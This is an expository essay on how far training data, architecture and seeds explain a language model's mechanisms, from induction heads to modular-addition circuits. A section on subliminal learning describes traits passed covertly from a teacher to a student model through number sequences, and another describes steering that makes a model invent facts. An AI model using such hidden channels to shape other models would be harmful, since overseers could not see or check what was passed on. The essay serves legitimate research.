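This limit concerns efficiency. A one-layer network with 12 heads, 768 numbers per position and 16-bit precision has hmp = 147,456, so the theorem doesn't rule out its solving the task on a text of a thousand tokens. The theorem also doesn't apply to a network that is right about most sequences but not all. For networks of ordinary size, the evidence comes from training. Sanford and colleagues report that an earlier team had difficulty training one-layer transformers on a version of the task but succeeded with two layers. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves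 that, for any k, two layers are also enough for a harder version in which the network must match the last k tokens instead of only one.

None of this shows that a given two-layer network does induction. Elhage and colleagues point out that unless second-layer heads use the output of first-layer heads, a two-layer model is just a one-layer model with extra heads. In the model they studied most closely, most heads were not substantially involved in this kind of composition. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes two-layer transformers whose loss fell suddenly during training, when induction circuits formed. Before that, first-layer heads had been reducing the loss directly, perhaps through skip-trigrams. After training, removing their direct effect on the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%. The architecture stayed the same throughout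 training, so it can't explain why the network could do the task at the end and not at the start.

A proof about an architecture can, however, reveal a little about a model's mechanism before anyone examines the weights. If a small enough network reliably continues very long repeated sequences, its mechanism must extend over more than one layer. This does not establish which algorithm the network uses, because Elhage and colleagues note that a second algorithm for induction is available in models with certain encodings of position. They gave their own model random tokens repeated three times to check which tokens its heads attended to, and they examined the weights to see whether the heads matched and copied tokens as their account required.

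The one-layer models studied by Elhage and colleagues also show an error that depends on both architecture and training text. An attention head stores where to attend separately from what to predict when it attends there. If one head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Other parts of the network could cancel the error, but pairs like this often appeared in the trained models. The architecture explains why a head that learns the correct phrases also promotes the wrong ones, but the training text is needed to explain why it learned the correct phrases.

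### Tokens and letters

Language models are known for miscounting letters in words. The usual explanation is that they don't process text letter by letter. A tokeniser first splits the text into pieces, so "DEEPSEEK" may become D/EEP/SEE/K, and the network receives each piece as an entry in a list of tokens.

Tokenization does not make it impossible for a model to count letters. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proves that the number of times a letter occurs in a word is the sum of its occurrences in the word's tokens. For the letter E in D/EEP/SEE/K, that is 0 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 4. Because the vocabulary is finite, a network could in principle store the letter counts for every token and add them up.

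Many trained models store much of the information needed to spell their tokens. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) tested whether models could spell single tokens after seeing a few examples. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94% of them perfectly, and Amber-6.7B only 59%. Both models split text into tokens, so tokenization alone doesn't explain the difference.

The explanation might still be right as a tendency. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models, none newer than the GPT-4o generation, on strings of 4 to 10 characters. The models counted a given letter correctly 77% of the time on average. Their success was almost uncorrelated with the number of tokens in the word (−0.05), and correlated more strongly with the word's length (−0.21) and the correct count itself (−0.31). Tokens mattered more when the models had to find a letter's position in the word. For GPT-4o, the best model,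 the strongest predictor of failure on those questions was the length of the token containing the letter.

Two other tests found similar results. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a word's length in letters mattered more than its number of tokens in tasks with spelling constraints. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), which is about counting list items rather than letters, every model did better on random strings, although these took about four times as many tokens per item. Random strings are also easier to tell apart, which may have helped. One model answered "12" for 85% of 11-item lists, which looks more like a preference for certain answers than trouble reading the input.

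These results count against the idea that more tokens mean more errors. They are weaker evidence against the idea that tokenisation causes errors at all, because every model in *CharBench* uses multi-letter tokens, and a word's letters are as hidden in one token as in three. A better test would compare a model that has an ordinary tokeniser with an otherwise identical model that reads single characters.

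In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models with 2 to 9 billion weights how often a letter occurs in a word. The correct answers 1, 2 and 3 were equally common, and the researchers took each model's most likely next token as its answer. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from random guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models nearly always output "1", while LLaMA's answers were spread almost evenly. Yet probes could decode the correct count from the activations at the end of the word with over 80% accuracy in most layers, even when the model went on to answer wrongly.

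The information was harder to decode at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. Datta's team also applied the model's final prediction step to activations from earlier layers, which gives a rough idea of what it would have answered if it had stopped there. Late layers shifted probability away from the correct count, and in LLaMA3.2-3B almost all of this shift happened in the final MLP. The researchers conclude that the models "compute the correct answer internally" and then suppress it. The probes don't establish this, since a network may carry information it doesn't use. A good test would be to ablate the suspect components and check whether the model then counts correctly. But if the letter counts are in the activations at all, tokenisation can't be keeping them out of the network.

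DeepSeek-R1 overcame the problem without a new tokeniser. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, spelled the word out letter by letter and reliably found one. Tokenisation can't explain why only R1 succeeded, but it helps explain why spelling the word out was useful, because this gives each letter its own token.

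### Constraints and levels

Philosophers call some explanations of limits *explanations by constraint*. In an example from the philosopher Marc Lange, a mother fails to divide 23 strawberries evenly among her three children without cutting any. She fails because 23 isn't divisible by 3, and describing how she handed them out wouldn't improve the explanation. Similarly, if a one-layer network is too small for induction on long texts, its size explains why it makes mistakes, and examining its weights is unnecessary.

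But arithmetic doesn't explain why the youngest child got seven strawberries and the others eight. It allows many other unequal divisions, so the explanation has to mention what the mother did. Likewise, the theorem about one-layer networks implies that a small network will answer some sequence wrongly, but not which sequence or what wrong answer it will give, because those depend on the weights.

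David Marr's three levels of analysis help to sort these questions. The *computational* level covers what a system computes and why, the *algorithmic* level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the *implementational* level covers the physical parts that carry them out. Marr's example was a cash register, which adds prices. Addition is the right operation because buying nothing should cost nothing, and the total shouldn't change if the goods are rung up in a different order or split into two piles and paid for separately. These constraints determine that the register should add, but not whether it should work in decimal or binary.

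An explanation that cites the training objective usually belongs to the computational level. For induction, such an explanation is that text often repeats itself, so a model lowers its loss by predicting whatever followed the current token last time. Marking each token with the token before it is one algorithm for doing this. Which heads do the marking is a further question, but I wouldn't put it at the implementational level, because that level better describes the chip. A limit set by the architecture rules out some algorithms, and occasionally leaves only one plausible kind.

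### Compact code and the data it needs

Lillicrap and Kording make the most ambitious case for explaining networks by how they are made. They note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students understand those lines. The trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can say in a useful way how they distinguish a cat from a dog. The argument has roughly three steps:

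1. At least so far, people have understood complex systems in a meaningful way only through compact descriptions.
2. The architecture, learning rule and loss function have compact descriptions, while the trained network has none that anyone knows of.
3. So people currently understand networks best through the architecture, learning rule and loss function.

They illustrate compactness with games. Three rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe without ever losing, although there are 255,168 possible games. Nobody has found similar rules for Go, and books that try to distil the game into principles haven't come close to matching good networks. They think the world itself prevents a compact description of object recognition. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, and that children and clowns often hold them. No short rule generates such facts, so a network that has learned many of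 them can't have a short description either.

This is a good argument for expecting no account of a large network to be both complete and compact. Elhage and colleagues' work on one-layer models provides some support for it. They consider the algorithm in these models no mystery, because anyone can read the skip-trigrams off the weights. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table of effects for a single head has about 2.5 billion entries, far too many to keep in mind.

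The code doesn't produce the network by itself. The same hundred lines produce a classifier of cats or of tumours, depending on the images. An explanation of why the supermarket's assistant uses cups therefore has to include the training data, and Lillicrap and Kording concede that nobody can communicate the data in a straightforward way. If compactness were the only standard, the weights might even be the better explanation. A model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 16 gigabytes. If it learned from 15 trillion tokens of about four characters each, its training text takes up about 60 terabytes, nearly 4,000 times as much.

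Lillicrap and Kording could reply that an explanation doesn't need all the data, because a summary such as "many of the recipes are American" is enough. I think this is correct, but it removes the asymmetry in step 2. If a partial summary of the data counts as understanding, so should a partial summary of the network, such as a description of an induction head, since both are short and leave out nearly everything.

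Lillicrap and Kording also propose a test for a useful description of a trained network: people could use it to build a powerful network without training. Nobody can do this for a whole language model, but people have done something close to it for small parts. Olah's colleague set the weights of a curve detector by hand, and Sanford and colleagues cite an explicit construction of a two-layer transformer that does induction. Lillicrap and Kording hedged their 2019 claim with "for the moment", so these cases limit the argument more than they refute it.

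Their argument about usefulness is stronger. Someone who has only the weights of an image classifier, and doesn't know how it learned, can do little with it beyond its original task, whereas someone who knows the architecture, loss and learning rule can train a new network on new data. That knowledge helps an engineer who wants to build another assistant, but it is much less helpful to one who has to predict what the present assistant will do tomorrow.

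A related view in neuroscience makes a weaker claim. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins argue that we can understand a complicated network through the constraints that shaped it, including its task and its architecture. Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues use networks in this way to ask *why* brains work as they do. For instance, people are unusually bad at recognising upside-down faces. Networks trained to recognise faces have the same weakness, but networks trained to recognise other objects don't show it as strongly. This suggests that the weakness results from optimising a system for upright faces rather than from a peculiarity of human biology.

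This sort of explanation answers Marr's "why" question at the computational level. It is convincing here because the researchers compared networks with different training, so they didn't have to assume that every feature of an optimised system serves a purpose. That assumption can be wrong. OpenAI's models were also heavily optimised, but their mentions of goblins were a by-product. Even a successful explanation of this sort doesn't show how a face-trained network recognises a face.

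### Hallucination and the training objective

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual pretraining objective leads language models to state plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations, even if the training text contains no errors. Their proof compares producing correct answers with the seemingly easier task of recognising them.

For each prompt c, they divide a finite set of plausible responses into valid ones, V_c, and errors, E_c. They assume that the training distribution contains only valid responses, and that the model's prompts follow the same distribution as the prompts in training. The recognition test is an even mixture of responses from the training distribution and errors drawn uniformly at random. One can use any language model to take this test, by counting a response as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/min|E_c|, where min|E_c| is the smallest number of possible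 errors for any prompt. For any such training distribution and any base model (a model after pretraining but before post-training), the theorem is

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − max|V_c| / min|E_c| − δ.

Here err is the probability that the model produces an error, and err_iiv (short for "Is-It-Valid") is the proportion of the recognition test it gets wrong. The fraction divides the largest number of valid responses for any prompt by min|E_c|. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. For the responses to which the model gives a probability above the threshold, δ is the difference between their total probability under the model and their total probability in the training distribution.

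Suppose every prompt asks for the birthday of someone the model knows nothing about, and the training distribution always gives the true date. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the true date and "I don't know". If a model gives all 365 dates the same probability, no response is above the threshold. So δ = 0, and the model rejects every response in the recognition test and gets half of them wrong. The theorem gives err ≥ 1 − 2/364, or about 99.5%. The actual error rate is 364/365, about 99.7%.

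A model that always says "I don't know" makes no generation errors. It gets half the recognition test wrong, but it puts all its probability on a response that never occurs in the training distribution, so δ = 1 and the bound falls below zero. The theorem therefore allows models that never hallucinate, provided they are badly calibrated.

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes δ small. They consider multiplying all the model's above-threshold probabilities by some factor and then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1. The slope of the loss with respect to this factor, at a factor of 1, has size δ. If δ isn't zero, a small adjustment to the factor would lower the loss, and training should find it if the network can represent something like it. This is a reason to expect good calibration, but it doesn't guarantee it. They also cite measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions,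 in which the pretrained model was well calibrated and reinforcement learning made it less so.

A further theorem covers arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, where no pattern could help. It assumes that the right answer to each prompt is a uniformly random choice, independent of the others. Let N be the number of training examples and sr the *singleton rate*, which is the number of prompts that received an answer exactly once in training, divided by N. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

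err ≥ sr − 2 / min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ.

Kalai and colleagues summarise their bound by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model should be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of them. The bound's correction terms matter unless the number of training examples is large. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the bound is only about 8% for a million examples and about 18% for a hundred million.

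The framework also determines what counts as a falsehood. *Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala's 2024 version had no notion of truth apart from the training documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia counted as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement that wasn't in Wikipedia. The 2025 version allows any division of responses into valid ones and errors, but still assumes that all the training text is valid. Real training text contains mistakes, and Kalai and colleagues expect these to raise the error rate further.

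The theorems don't involve transformers or attention, so they apply very generally but can't explain why one transformer hallucinates more than another with the same calibration and the same score on the recognition test. They also concern base models, whereas most people use models after post-training. For post-trained models, Kalai and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on how tests are scored. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, then even a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score. They found that nine out of ten influential benchmarks graded answers this way. They propose penalising wrong answers instead, and telling models the penalty. With a penalty of nine points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%. The arithmetic shows that benchmarks reward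 guessing, but only empirical evidence can show whether developers' efforts to score well on them made a particular model guess.

*entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, an online post, describes a finding about internal mechanisms from Anthropic's 2025 study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model's refusal response is active by default, and features that indicate a known entity suppress it. Anthropic hypothesises that many hallucinations occur when this suppression misfires. For example, the model might recognise the name Marta Veld without knowing anything else about her, and so fail to decline a question about her birthday.

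Ferrando and colleagues, in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar representations in another model, in the form of directions in its activations. By steering along these directions, they could make the model refuse to answer questions about entities it knew, or invent attributes of entities it didn't know when it would otherwise have refused. They had identified the directions with a tool trained on the base model's activations, but steering along them also affected refusals in the chat model. They infer that fine-tuning for chat repurposed an existing mechanism.

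The theorem gives a reason to expect errors at some overall rate, but it doesn't identify which birthday the model will get wrong. The circuit helps to explain why a model answers one question and declines another. The circuit evidence doesn't explain why the model needs so little familiarity with a name to stop refusing, and rewards for guessing during post-training might be part of the reason. Steering shows that a change in these representations can produce a hallucination, but not how many ordinary hallucinations start this way.

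The statistical explanation and the circuit explanation don't cover the same errors. Kalai and colleagues count DeepSeek-V3's wrong answers about the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as hallucinations. The model presumably recognised the word, so a circuit that separates known names from unknown ones is unlikely to have caused these errors. One statistical explanation can cover errors produced by quite different mechanisms, which makes it useful for estimating how many errors there will be, but not for repairing the network.

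### "It only predicts the next token"

Training a language model only to predict the next token doesn't rule out that it can reason, plan or understand, though some critics argue that it does. Most models people use are also no longer trained only this way, because post-training often rewards whole answers.

Predicting one token at a time doesn't restrict which texts a system can produce. For any probability distribution over texts,

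P(w₁ w₂ w₃) = P(w₁) · P(w₂ | w₁) · P(w₃ | w₁ w₂),

and so on for longer texts. Take the distribution of everything a brilliant mathematician might write. A good enough next-token predictor would reproduce it exactly. Kalai and colleagues make the same point when they observe that human speakers also produce one word at a time. They add the condition that this ignores computation, which is important, because a real network has to make each prediction with a limited number of layers.

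They also describe a next-token predictor that does lack an ability, a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. When it has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…", its input is only "out of" in both cases, so it can't choose reliably between "her mind" and "his mind". If the two prompts are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time. A transformer can use the first word of the sentence. Both models predict the next token, so the trigram model's failure must come from its two-word window.

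The critics' argument commits what Millière and Buckner call the Re-description Fallacy, because it doesn't show that no next-token predictor could have the ability. The same reasoning would imply that a piano can't produce harmony because it is only a set of hammers hitting strings. Sanford and colleagues' theorem avoids the fallacy because it derives a failure from the network's size and number of layers.

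The critics' argument is strongest as a claim that fluent answers are weak evidence of an ability, rather than that models can't have it. Pretraining rewards accurate predictions, and where a shortcut predicts the training text as well as a real ability would, the objective gives no reason to expect the real ability. The text also comes from people who can reason, so a model that imitates it well will sound as if it can reason whether or not it can. Anyone who claims that a model has an ability therefore needs better evidence than fluency. For example, GPT-4 succeeded with the Celsius formula but not with a rarer formula of the same form.

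I find this defence persuasive as a warning about evidence, but it doesn't show that a particular model lacks a particular ability. Showing that requires distinguishing the trick from the ability, either by testing inputs on which they give different results or by examining the model's internal mechanism. Elhage and colleagues did both for induction. They used sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help. When a sequence repeated, the induction heads still attended to the right places. Their small model had learned this procedure from next-token prediction alone.

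## Whether the training set-up determines the mechanism

Lillicrap and Kording's preference for the short code that produces a network suggests a bolder argument, on which nobody needs to look inside a trained network at all:

1. The training set-up determines the mechanism.
2. Anyone who knows what determines a thing has the means of explaining it.
3. So anyone who knows the training set-up has the means of explaining the mechanism.

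The meaning of Premise 1 depends on what counts as the set-up. If the set-up includes everything, even the random seed, the premise is nearly trivial, because a computer that repeats a calculation from the same starting point gets the same weights. Large training runs can be an exception, because they split their sums across many chips, and adding numbers in a different order can change the rounding. But people who explain a model by its training rarely know the seed. At best they know the data and the architecture, and whether these two determine the mechanism is an empirical question.

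### Repeating a training run

If the set-up is complete, the weak point is premise 2. The definition of π determines its trillionth digit, but someone who knows the definition still has to calculate the digit. Similarly, an engineer with the complete recipe for the supermarket's assistant, including the seed, can run the training again at great expense, but she will get the same weights the supermarket already has. She still has to examine the network to find out how it gets from "pancakes" to "cups".

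The second run could still help her explain how the mechanism developed, but only once she knew what the mechanism was. She could save the weights at many points during the run, or change one part of the training set-up and compare the results.

Premise 2 does hold in very simple cases. Anyone who knows the toy network's single training example can predict, without running the training, that the network will end up multiplying by 3, but nobody can make this kind of prediction for a large language model.

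A better version of the argument relies on inspecting other networks. A doctor knows roughly where a patient's liver is without opening her up, because anatomists have opened many other bodies and found it in the same place. If networks with the same data and architecture always developed the same mechanism, researchers could dissect one and then infer the mechanism of the others from their data and architecture alone. The *universality hypothesis* is the idea that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits.

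### Behaviour on familiar inputs

Researchers can test how much the seed matters by training the same model several times with different seeds. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) did this in *PolyPythias* with Pythia, a family of language models with public training data. They compared ten runs with the same data and architecture at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. The seed determined the starting weights and how the training text was shuffled into batches.

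Models of the same size got nearly the same scores on multiple-choice tests. Only two of the 50 runs were clear outliers. Both were at the largest size and had sudden jumps in their loss during training.

The individual answers varied more. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. By the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. If every question had four equally popular options, two models would choose the same one about five times in eight. The models are small and often wrong, and two models' guesses are unlikely to match.

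*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) reports a similar split for next-word prediction. During training, models with different seeds become more similar in their predictions of frequent words and function words, such as "the". Their predictions of other tokens may be further apart after training than before it, even though each model improves throughout.

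Sometimes the seed even affects whether training works. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes eight training runs that differed only in their starting weights and the order of the data. Five models reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) between 19.0 and 19.7. The other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5.

Some of the apparent variation between runs comes from the tests. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes fine-tuning two sizes of BERT, an older language model from Google, 1,000 times each. The smaller model's error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but an estimated 0.21 points would remain with an unlimited supply of test questions. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. How much the random seed matters therefore depends partly on the architecture.

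Training data and architecture are a good guide to a model's average performance on inputs like its training examples, if training went normally. They are a much weaker guide to its answer to a particular question.

### Behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Suppose the toy network has a second input and a second weight, so that it computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It learns from one example, in which both inputs are 2 and the correct answer is 6. Any two weights that add up to 3 give the correct answer. Training changes both weights by the same amount, since the inputs are equal. A network that starts with weights of 1 and 0 therefore ends with 2 and 1, and one that starts with 0 and 1 ends with 1 and 2.

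These networks give the same answer whenever the two inputs are equal, but if the inputs are 4 and 0, the first network gives 8 and the second gives 4. The data and architecture don't determine which answer is right, or which one a network will give.

This problem is called *underspecification*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on the usual tests but behave differently elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) is about this problem. Van der Wal and colleagues cite it among the studies showing that slight random differences in training can lead to substantially different outcomes.

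In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every copy started with the same pretrained weights and learned from the same examples, from the MNLI collection. The copies differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

On new MNLI examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions, and 526 of the 9,815 questions were answered incorrectly by every model.

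The researchers then used a harder set of sentences to detect models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from another if it uses the same words. This fails for "the doctor visited the lawyer", which doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On questions like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

The training data helps to explain why even the best models did poorly, because a shortcut that works on most training examples is easy to learn. But all 100 models had the same data and architecture, so neither can explain why one model was right two thirds of the time and another was never right.

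The models also seem to have differed internally. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the more successful ones as using syntax and the rest as using a strategy close to ignoring word order. It also reports Juneja and colleagues' finding that the two groups occupy separate regions of low loss, so moving gradually from one group's weights to the other's would pass through weights that perform worse than either.

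The models were reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories of unfamiliar sentences in the harder set. They diverged where the training examples fit more than one rule, and McCoy and colleagues suggest that models with stronger built-in preferences might diverge less. Knowing the data and architecture isn't enough to predict what a particular model will do on these ambiguous inputs, so someone has to test that model, though not necessarily look inside it.

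### A love of cats in a list of numbers

Training data can also have effects that nobody would expect from reading the data. In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, one language model (the student) learns from text written by another (the teacher). *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the experiment. The researchers tell the teacher that it is obsessed with cats and ask it to continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". The student's training text never mentions cats, but after fine-tuning, the student sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several OpenAI models and in the open model Qwen2.5-7B, and another team found it in a Gemma model.

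The trait passes from teacher to student when the two started from the same weights. Perhaps the easiest change that lets such a student imitate the teacher's numbers also gives it some of the teacher's fondness for cats, whereas a student that started from different weights would have to change in some other way.

The numbers cause the student's preference for cats, at least by the interventionist test, if numbers from an ordinary teacher would not have had this effect. But their meaning doesn't explain the preference. A good explanation would have to cite where the numbers came from and which weights the student had when it learned from them, because someone who knew only the training text and the network's architecture would have no reason to expect a preference for cats.

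*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, subliminal learning may be less general than it first seemed, but it would still be a case where the same text teaches a model different things depending on the rest of the training set-up.

### Clocks and pizzas

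Two networks can also give the same answers to every possible input but compute them in different ways. The best-known evidence comes from modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that 10 + 3 = 1.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers from 0 to 58, wrapping around to 0 at 59. There are 3,481 such sums, and the networks learned from 80% of them. The researchers identified two algorithms, which are easier to follow on a clock face with 12 hours.

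In the *clock* algorithm, the network first places each number on a circle. With 12 at 0° and 30° for each hour, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. It then adds the angles to get 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or one o'clock. The network stores coordinates instead of angles, so it has to add them with trigonometric identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y.

This means multiplying a quantity that depends on the first number by one that depends on the second. Attention can do this because it multiplies information from each position by an attention weight that can depend on the input. Finally, the network scores each candidate answer by how close its angle is to the total.

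The *pizza* algorithm starts with the same circle but takes the *midpoint* of the two numbers, which doesn't require multiplying them together. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is inside the circle, at an angle of 15°. The numbers 5 and 8 also add up to 1, and their midpoint is at 195°, in the opposite direction, so both midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, and the network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint, like finding which slice of pizza a piece of pepperoni is on.

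It can do this by doubling the angle, since twice 15° is 30° and twice 195° is 390°, and both point to one o'clock. Ordinary neurons can approximately double an angle because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two neurons that output zero for negative inputs can together compute an absolute value.

The pizza algorithm has a weakness. If two numbers are opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which is on every line. More generally, the closer the midpoint is to the centre, the weaker the score for the correct answer:

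| Sum on a 12-hour clock | Clock's score for the correct answer | Pizza's score for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 5 + 8 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 1 | 0 |

When 59 numbers are spaced evenly around a circle, no two are exactly opposite. Networks also use several circles that arrange the numbers differently, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another.

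The researchers used this weakness to distinguish the two algorithms. They compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention they had fixed so that it couldn't depend on the input. In the fixed-attention network, the score for the correct answer depended heavily on the distance between the two numbers, as it does in the pizza algorithm. When they kept only one of this network's circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores, and the clock formula about 75%. With three circles left, its accuracy fell to 91.4%, while the ordinary transformer's stayed at 100%.

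In their main experiments, Zhong and colleagues varied three features of the architecture: the network's width, from 32 to 512; its depth, from one to four layers; and its *attention rate*, which sets the mix between fixed attention (0) and ordinary attention (1). In one-layer networks, low attention rates led to pizzas and high ones to clocks, with a fairly sharp transition between them. Wider networks needed a higher attention rate to become clocks.

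The task and the kind of training data were the same throughout, so these experiments are evidence that the data don't determine the mechanism. They are weaker evidence that data and architecture together don't determine it, because the researchers varied the architecture. In an appendix, they report that a very wide network with ordinary attention learned the pizza mechanism "after several tries", which suggests that the random seed matters too, but they don't describe the other attempts.

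The networks also learned solutions other than the two named ones. Only about 34% of the one-layer networks and 6 to 12% of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles. The others used lines and more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

### One algorithm or two

Two papers from 2025 argue that the clock and the pizza are more similar than they look. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compare both to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by its remainders. For example, 14 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 4 when divided by 5.

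Each neuron in the networks responds most strongly to numbers spaced at regular intervals, and the neuron's *frequency* determines the size of the interval. Neurons with one frequency leave many candidates for the answer, but combining a few frequencies leaves only one strong candidate. This is an approximate version of the theorem, because 59 is prime and so the groups can't correspond exactly to remainders. The researchers found this pattern in transformers with both kinds of attention, in networks without attention, and in networks with one to four layers.

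McCracken and colleagues call this an *abstract* algorithm and accept that networks can implement it through different circuits. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that the clock, as Zhong's team described it, occurs naturally. They examined the inputs to the first layer of neurons in hundreds of trained networks. With both fixed and ordinary attention, these inputs formed nearly the same pattern, a disc of midpoints, as in the pizza algorithm. They found the same disc in a clock network that Zhong's team had published.

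Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also studied a network that receives the two numbers side by side instead of combining them first. Its first layer formed a torus, the shape of a doughnut's surface. The disc is a flattened torus, so they count all these networks as one family and consider the universality hypothesis possible again.

The two networks that Zhong and his colleagues compared did respond differently when the researchers removed circles, and that difference still needs an explanation. Much of the dispute is about how different two computations must be to count as different algorithms. That question probably has no single answer, since thousands of circuit explanations fit even one small XOR network.

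Whether the universality hypothesis holds therefore depends on how detailed the description of the mechanism is. If it is enough to say that the network combines several frequencies to single out the answer, then the task and a fairly broad class of architectures seem to determine the mechanism. The architecture also affects the number of frequencies. With 59 numbers, a simple one-layer network without learned embeddings uses all 29 possible frequencies, but adding learned embeddings reduces this to a handful. McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why.

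An engineer who wants to ablate part of the network needs to know *which* frequencies it uses, and this seems to depend on the seed. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses early training in a simplified network with small starting weights. Frequencies compete within each neuron, and each starts with a random size and alignment (its "lottery ticket"). Those that start better aligned generally grow faster.

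In this special case, someone who knew the seed could predict a good deal about the mechanism without completing the run, as premise 2 implies. The prediction relies on a mathematical theory of one very simple task, developed after other researchers had looked inside trained networks and found the circles. It also uses the starting weights, which a description of the data and architecture does not include.

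### Circuits that recur in language models

Researchers cannot compare the whole algorithms of two large language models in this way, but they can check whether particular parts recur. Induction heads are the best example. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more research on how training shapes models, treats them as a success story because researchers have studied them throughout training and in different settings.

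The timing of learning also looks similar across runs. In the Pythia models, accuracy starts to improve after about a thousand steps, or roughly two billion tokens, whatever the model's size or seed. Van der Wal and colleagues note that earlier studies found induction heads and several other circuits forming at about this point. They didn't look for these circuits in their new runs, so this is indirect evidence that the same circuits form each time. They also found that probes could decode linguistic information, such as parts of speech, about equally well across seeds.

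*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It maps the internal organisation of four models trained in the same setting with different seeds and reports "an astonishing degree of universality" in their large-scale structure. It also reports some differences but didn't investigate their source.

Individual attention heads are less consistent. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) retrained 26 small transformer designs with different seeds, most of them 50 times each and the largest five times each. They matched each head in one model to the head in the same layer of another model with the most similar attention pattern, then scored the similarity, with 1 meaning the patterns were identical.

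In a typical eight-layer model, the average score was about 1 in the first layer but only about 0.7 in the fifth. Allowing matches from other layers raised the scores only slightly. Middle layers were the least stable, particularly in deeper models, and scores fell as the prompts got longer. The representation that passes from layer to layer was more stable than the heads that write to it. Using a version of the optimiser that keeps weights small more effectively made the heads considerably more alike.

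These scores compare only where heads attend, not what they copy, and two heads that attend differently can still contribute to the same result. The scores are still a reason for caution about transferring a circuit diagram from one model to another, especially as Bali and colleagues found that the unstable heads in deeper layers tended to matter more than their neighbours.

A circuit's location can change even when its function doesn't. *Position* reports Rivière and Trott's finding that the attention heads most responsible for working out the meaning of ambiguous words are in different layers in models trained from different seeds. *What, Where, and How* (2026) describes a similar pattern in two models trained on computer code. Both had circuits for the same concepts, but they processed those concepts at different depths and built them up differently over the layers. The two models differed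 in several ways, so the comparison can't show whether the seed, the data or the architecture was responsible.

Researchers can rarely repeat these comparisons on the models people use. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) acknowledges that most models come without versions trained from other random seeds, and that the available versions aren't a representative sample of the models developers could have trained.

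An engineer can infer some of a model's mechanisms from its training data and architecture if researchers have studied similar models. If she knows only that a supermarket's assistant is a large transformer trained on ordinary text, she can be fairly confident that it has induction heads, because researchers have found them in many such models. She would have to examine the model itself to find out which heads they are. If she wants to know how the assistant chooses between cups and grams, and nobody has studied that choice in similar models, the data and architecture give her a list of plausible mechanisms to test.

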